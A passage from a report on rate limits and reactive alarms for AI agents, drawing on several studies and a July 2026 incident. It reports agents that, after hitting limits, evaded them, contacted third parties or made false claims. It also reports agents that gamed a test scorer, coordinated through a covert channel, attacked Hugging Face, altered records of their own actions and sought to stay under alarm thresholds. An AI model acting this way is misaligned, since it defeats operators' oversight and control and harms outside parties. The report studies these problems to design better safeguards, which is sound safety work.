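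- The developer trained the agent on tasks with the same cap and rewarded only finished work, so it learned to stop before 100 without anyone stating the rule.
- The agent is pursuing a harmful goal and keeps its activity low to avoid an alarm.

The hourly counts could be identical in all three cases, so the company would have to change the limit, or what the agent knows about it, to find out which explanation is right. The table shows the expected number of requests an hour from an agent with plenty of work to do.

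| What the company does | Agent obeys a stated limit | Agent trained under a cap of 100 | Agent hides from an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the cap to 200 and announces it | Up to 200 | Near 100 at first | Just under 200 |
| Raises the cap to 200 in secret | At most 100 | Near 100 | Just under 100 |
| Keeps the rule but announces that nobody is counting | At most 100 | Near 100 | More than 100 |

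Telling an agent that nobody is counting its actions should change its behavior only if it is trying to avoid detection. Even then, it might stay below 100 actions if it suspects a test.

### Agents and software that obey a limit

Some ordinary software is designed in a way that produces a cluster of activity just below a limit. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between a group of agents and the AI company whose model they use. Such companies often report with each reply how many requests the customer has left. The program reads these notices and by default pauses the agents when no more than two requests, and no more than about 10% of the allowance, remain. Under a limit of 50 requests a minute, the agents would stop at about 48 without the model making any decision about the limit.

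HIVEMIND also searches for the heaviest load the provider will accept. It gradually allows more simultaneous requests while replies arrive quickly, and halves the number after an error. An attacker searching for a threshold could produce the same pattern.

In April 2026 Agyemang and colleagues ran 11 coding agents on one API key, and three crashed after using about 45,000 tokens each. In simulations on a mock server with ten or more agents, between 72% and 100% of the agents failed without coordination, compared with at most 18% when the HIVEMIND program coordinated them. In tests on real models running locally, no agents failed even without HIVEMIND, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works with a commercial provider.

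Language models can also take a limit into account themselves. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents separate budgets for web searches and page visits, and ended a run when either ran out. Some agents saw a running count of what they had used and had left. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of difficult research questions.

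| Running count | Budget for each tool | Average searches | Average page visits | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% |
| No | 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% |
| No | 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% |
| Yes | 10 | 8.48 | 1.09 | 12.8% |

Agents without the count made about 14 searches whether the budget was 30 or 100. With a budget of 10 they made about eight, but this could happen even if they didn't know about the budget, because many would have run into it. A fixed cap can therefore make totals cluster at the cap just by cutting runs short.

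Agents that saw the count made slightly more searches under the same budget, visited nearly twice as many pages and answered more questions correctly. Knowing the limit seems to have changed how they used their allowance more than how much they used. The count came with an instruction to make the best use of the available resources, and an agent that follows it could easily finish close to its limit.

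Poor judgement can have the same effect. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that models are bad at saving limited tool calls for the questions where the calls help most. On one task, GPT-5.5 searched the web for 32% of the questions and scored no better on average than without searching.

A cluster just under a published limit is weak evidence of bad intent. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is hiding something and always stays just below the limit, while 30% of honest agents also finish there. Seeing an agent in that range raises the probability that it is hiding something from 0.1% to about 0.33%.

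These experiments used harmless tasks, as did *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which gave agents a hard budget and a price for each tool. None of them tested whether an agent with a harmful goal would use its knowledge of a limit to avoid detection.

### Limits learned in training

Training could produce the same cluster even if the agent never sees a limit or a count. Suppose a developer ends every practice task after 50 tool calls and gives no reward for unfinished work. The agent can submit its answer at any time, and each extra check makes the answer a little more likely to be right. The agent then earns the most reward by checking until just before the cutoff and then submitting. If the developer also subtracts a little reward for every call, submitting much earlier may earn more.

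An agent trained this way might still stop near 50 calls after its owner raises the limit to 200. Under a new limit of 30, it might keep running out of calls before it submits anything. None of the experiments described here trained agents under one limit and then tested them under another, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

### After "too many requests"

An agent that hits a limit may try to get around it. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when an ordinary task goes wrong without an attacker. They simulated seven errors, including a missing file, a web page that doesn't exist and a website that replies "Too Many Requests". They tested OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.20, and ran a small pilot with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The models ran in five agent programs, which supply the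 tools and carry out the model's commands.

Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (65%) included at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity. The 406 successful runs without an error included only one such action. Another language model labelled the actions, and its labels for the type of behaviour matched those of human experts 96.5% of the time. The next table leaves out the pilot.

| Error | Runs | Runs with unsafe behaviour |
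|---|---|---|
| Too many requests | 180 | 91.7% |
| File that needs administrator access | 180 | 89.4% |
| Missing file | 180 | 80.6% |
| Permission denied | 180 | 80.0% |
| Page not found | 840 | 69.5% |
| Page only partly retrieved | 180 | 14.4% |
| Missing software component | 180 | 10.6% |

The rate limit has the highest figure for attempted evasion, partly because Jha and colleagues count repeated retries, though not a single retry, as an attempt to evade it. Repeated retries are much like a person reloading a page five times.

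Many of the agents did more than retry, however. In 72 rate-limited runs with GPT-5, the labels include 22 cases of contacting a third party or preparing to, and 16 of making false or unsupported claims. In one run, an agent that couldn't download a dataset went looking for other copies, found the website owner's CV and wrote to the address on it to ask for the file. (The email tool only simulated sending.)

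The software around the model greatly affected how often it tried to evade the limit. GPT-5 did so in 17 of 18 runs with one agent program, HAL, but in only 2 of 18 with OpenAI's Codex. However, Codex accounted for 14 of the 16 false or unsupported claims.

Operators who block an agent should therefore consider what it will do next. If a reactive limit tightens after a false alarm, an agent that was behaving properly may start behaving in ways that would justify an alarm. A delay might be safer than an error message. HIVEMIND waits and retries when the model provider refuses a request, so the agent receives only a slow reply. Agyemang and colleagues did not test whether this prevents unsafe behaviour, and retrying wouldn't help with a website that never accepts the request.

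### Stopping agents after a fixed number of steps

Runs with unsafe behaviour were longer on average, so Jha and colleagues also examined the effect of stopping every agent after a fixed number of steps. The last column of the table is based on the additional assumption that 5% of tasks encounter one of these errors and the rest would otherwise succeed.

| Maximum steps | Unsafe runs prevented | Successful error-free runs cut short | Good runs lost for each unsafe run prevented |
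|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.8% | 49.8% | 21 |
| 5 | 50.1% | 35.5% | 21 |
| 10 | 20.0% | 10.6% | 16 |
| 20 | 5.3% | 4.4% | 25 |

These trade-offs are worthwhile only if the unsafe actions are very harmful. A single cap for every task and program is also crude, since some legitimate tasks take many more steps than others. Jha and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each task, which would make it a context-set limit.

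A reactive limit could treat an error as a risk signal. For example, the software could allow an agent at most five more steps after a website first refuses its request. This would not affect error-free runs, but it would stop some agents that could have recovered safely. Jha and colleagues report results only for fixed caps.

An earlier study, *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), shows how hard it is to judge whether a model copes well with limits. It gave 12 models 70 security challenges on a server that limited requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro hit the limit in 38.1% of its runs and still succeeded in 34.3% of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures were 16.4% and 46.9%. Dawson and colleagues take results like these as a sign that advanced models adapt well.

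But they report no comparison runs without the limit, so the models might have solved many more challenges if the server had accepted every request. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 52 refusals in each run where it hit the limit, which suggests that it often kept sending requests. Llama 3.3 70B hit the limit in only 2.1% of runs but solved no challenges, and a model that makes few useful requests can stay under a limit without any skill at managing it.

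### A group that stays below every individual limit

A group of agents can do a lot of harm even if each one stays under its own limit. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate.

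METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how OpenAI's software would score their work. METR used AI tools to analyse much of the evidence, so some of its more detailed figures are uncertain.

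The 70,000 messages and files average about 58 per agent, or one every two hours over the whole period. Many agents were active for only part of that time and would have sent theirs faster. Even so, a limit of 60 messages an hour per agent might rarely have stopped anything. A count across all agents would have shown more than 500 an hour on a channel that was not supposed to exist.

If each agent is capped at 100 actions an hour, 700 agents can take 70,000 actions an hour between them. To keep the group below 1,000 an hour, the operator would have to allow each agent only one, which would make honest agents useless. The operator could instead limit the total, but then one busy agent might use up the others' allowance.

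Cooperation also makes each action more useful. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them, so the others didn't have to use their own allowance searching. Agents also divided up the work. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active.

Individual budgets can encourage some kinds of risk. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks but help the group. An agent near the end of its budget has less to lose. A cumulative budget still caps that agent's total activity, but its last few actions may be the most dangerous.

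A group limit has to count activity at a point that all the agents share, as a card network does when it counts guesses from thousands of shops. A program like HIVEMIND could count the requests that pass through it, but it would miss any that took another route. In July, some agents reached the internet through a hacked machine that an unrelated customer had rented. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, so METR's report does not assess whether a group limit would have prevented the attack.

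### Hiding from a check that did not exist

The July incident is also evidence that agents with an improper goal will try to avoid detection. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate answers that ExploitGym would accept. But they had read a paper about the tests and believed the scoring software would check how they got each answer, which OpenAI had not implemented.

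At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts expressed interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. This is evidence that some agents try to hide what they did, but not that they keep their number of actions below a limit.

*FinVault* (2026), a set of safety tests for financial agents, includes a scenario closer to a rate limit. An attacker tries to make an agent split a large transfer into smaller ones to avoid a reporting threshold. Because the attacker supplies the goal, failing this test doesn't show that an agent would avoid the threshold on its own initiative.

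The agents' mistaken belief that OpenAI had such a check discouraged them from using an easy cheat that would have worked, but it also led them to attempt more ambitious ones, including the attack on Hugging Face. A limit could likewise stop simple misuse but push a persistent agent toward something worse. The incident can't show how often this happens, because there was no comparison group of agents that believed OpenAI had no such check.

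METR also noticed that the agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, although a scorer with full access could have read that too. It isn't sure why, but raises the possibility that training had taught them not to worry about scorers reading it, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning. If so, the agents learned something about which behaviour gets checked, even though nobody told them. They might learn where a rate limit is set in the same way.

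### Whether agents learn to avoid a reactive limit

One objection to reactive limits is that each time the limit tightens, the agent learns something about what triggers it. The automated attackers that tested RATION used this kind of feedback to revise their attacks. In a group, one agent that sets off an alarm can warn hundreds of others. The problem would be worse if a developer penalised agents during training whenever the alarm fired, because training would then favour any behaviour that avoided the alarm, including harmful behaviour just below its threshold.

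An alarm that hasn't gone off is much weaker evidence of safety once agents know how to avoid triggering it. This matters most if the operator relies on that evidence. Fixed caps have less of this problem, because nobody thinks requests are harmless just because an agent makes fewer than 100 an hour.

However, agents that avoid the alarm still have to take fewer actions if the alarm's level is below the fixed cap it replaced. If 700 agents all stay at an alarm level of 60 actions an hour, they can take 42,000 an hour in total, compared with 70,000 under a cap of 100. If the alarm fires when the group's total reaches 5,000 an hour, they can average only about seven each. Random thresholds would make what agents learn about the alarm's level less reliable, but would also cause some inconvenience to honest users.

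Both arguments can be right, because the objection concerns the alarm as a source of information and the reply concerns it as a restriction. An operator can partly separate these uses by enforcing a limit that agents know about and sending subtler warning signs to human reviewers without reacting at once. Banks do something similar when they report suspicious deposits without telling the customer. However, harm can continue until a reviewer acts, and a fast agent may need only minutes to cause it.

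None of these studies ran the same capable agents under both a fixed limit and a reactive one, so the case for either rests mostly on calculation and on experience with other systems. A direct test would give agents a task with a tempting but harmful shortcut, and vary the type of limit and what the agents know about it. It would measure how much harm the agents do before they are detected and how much legitimate work each limit prevents.
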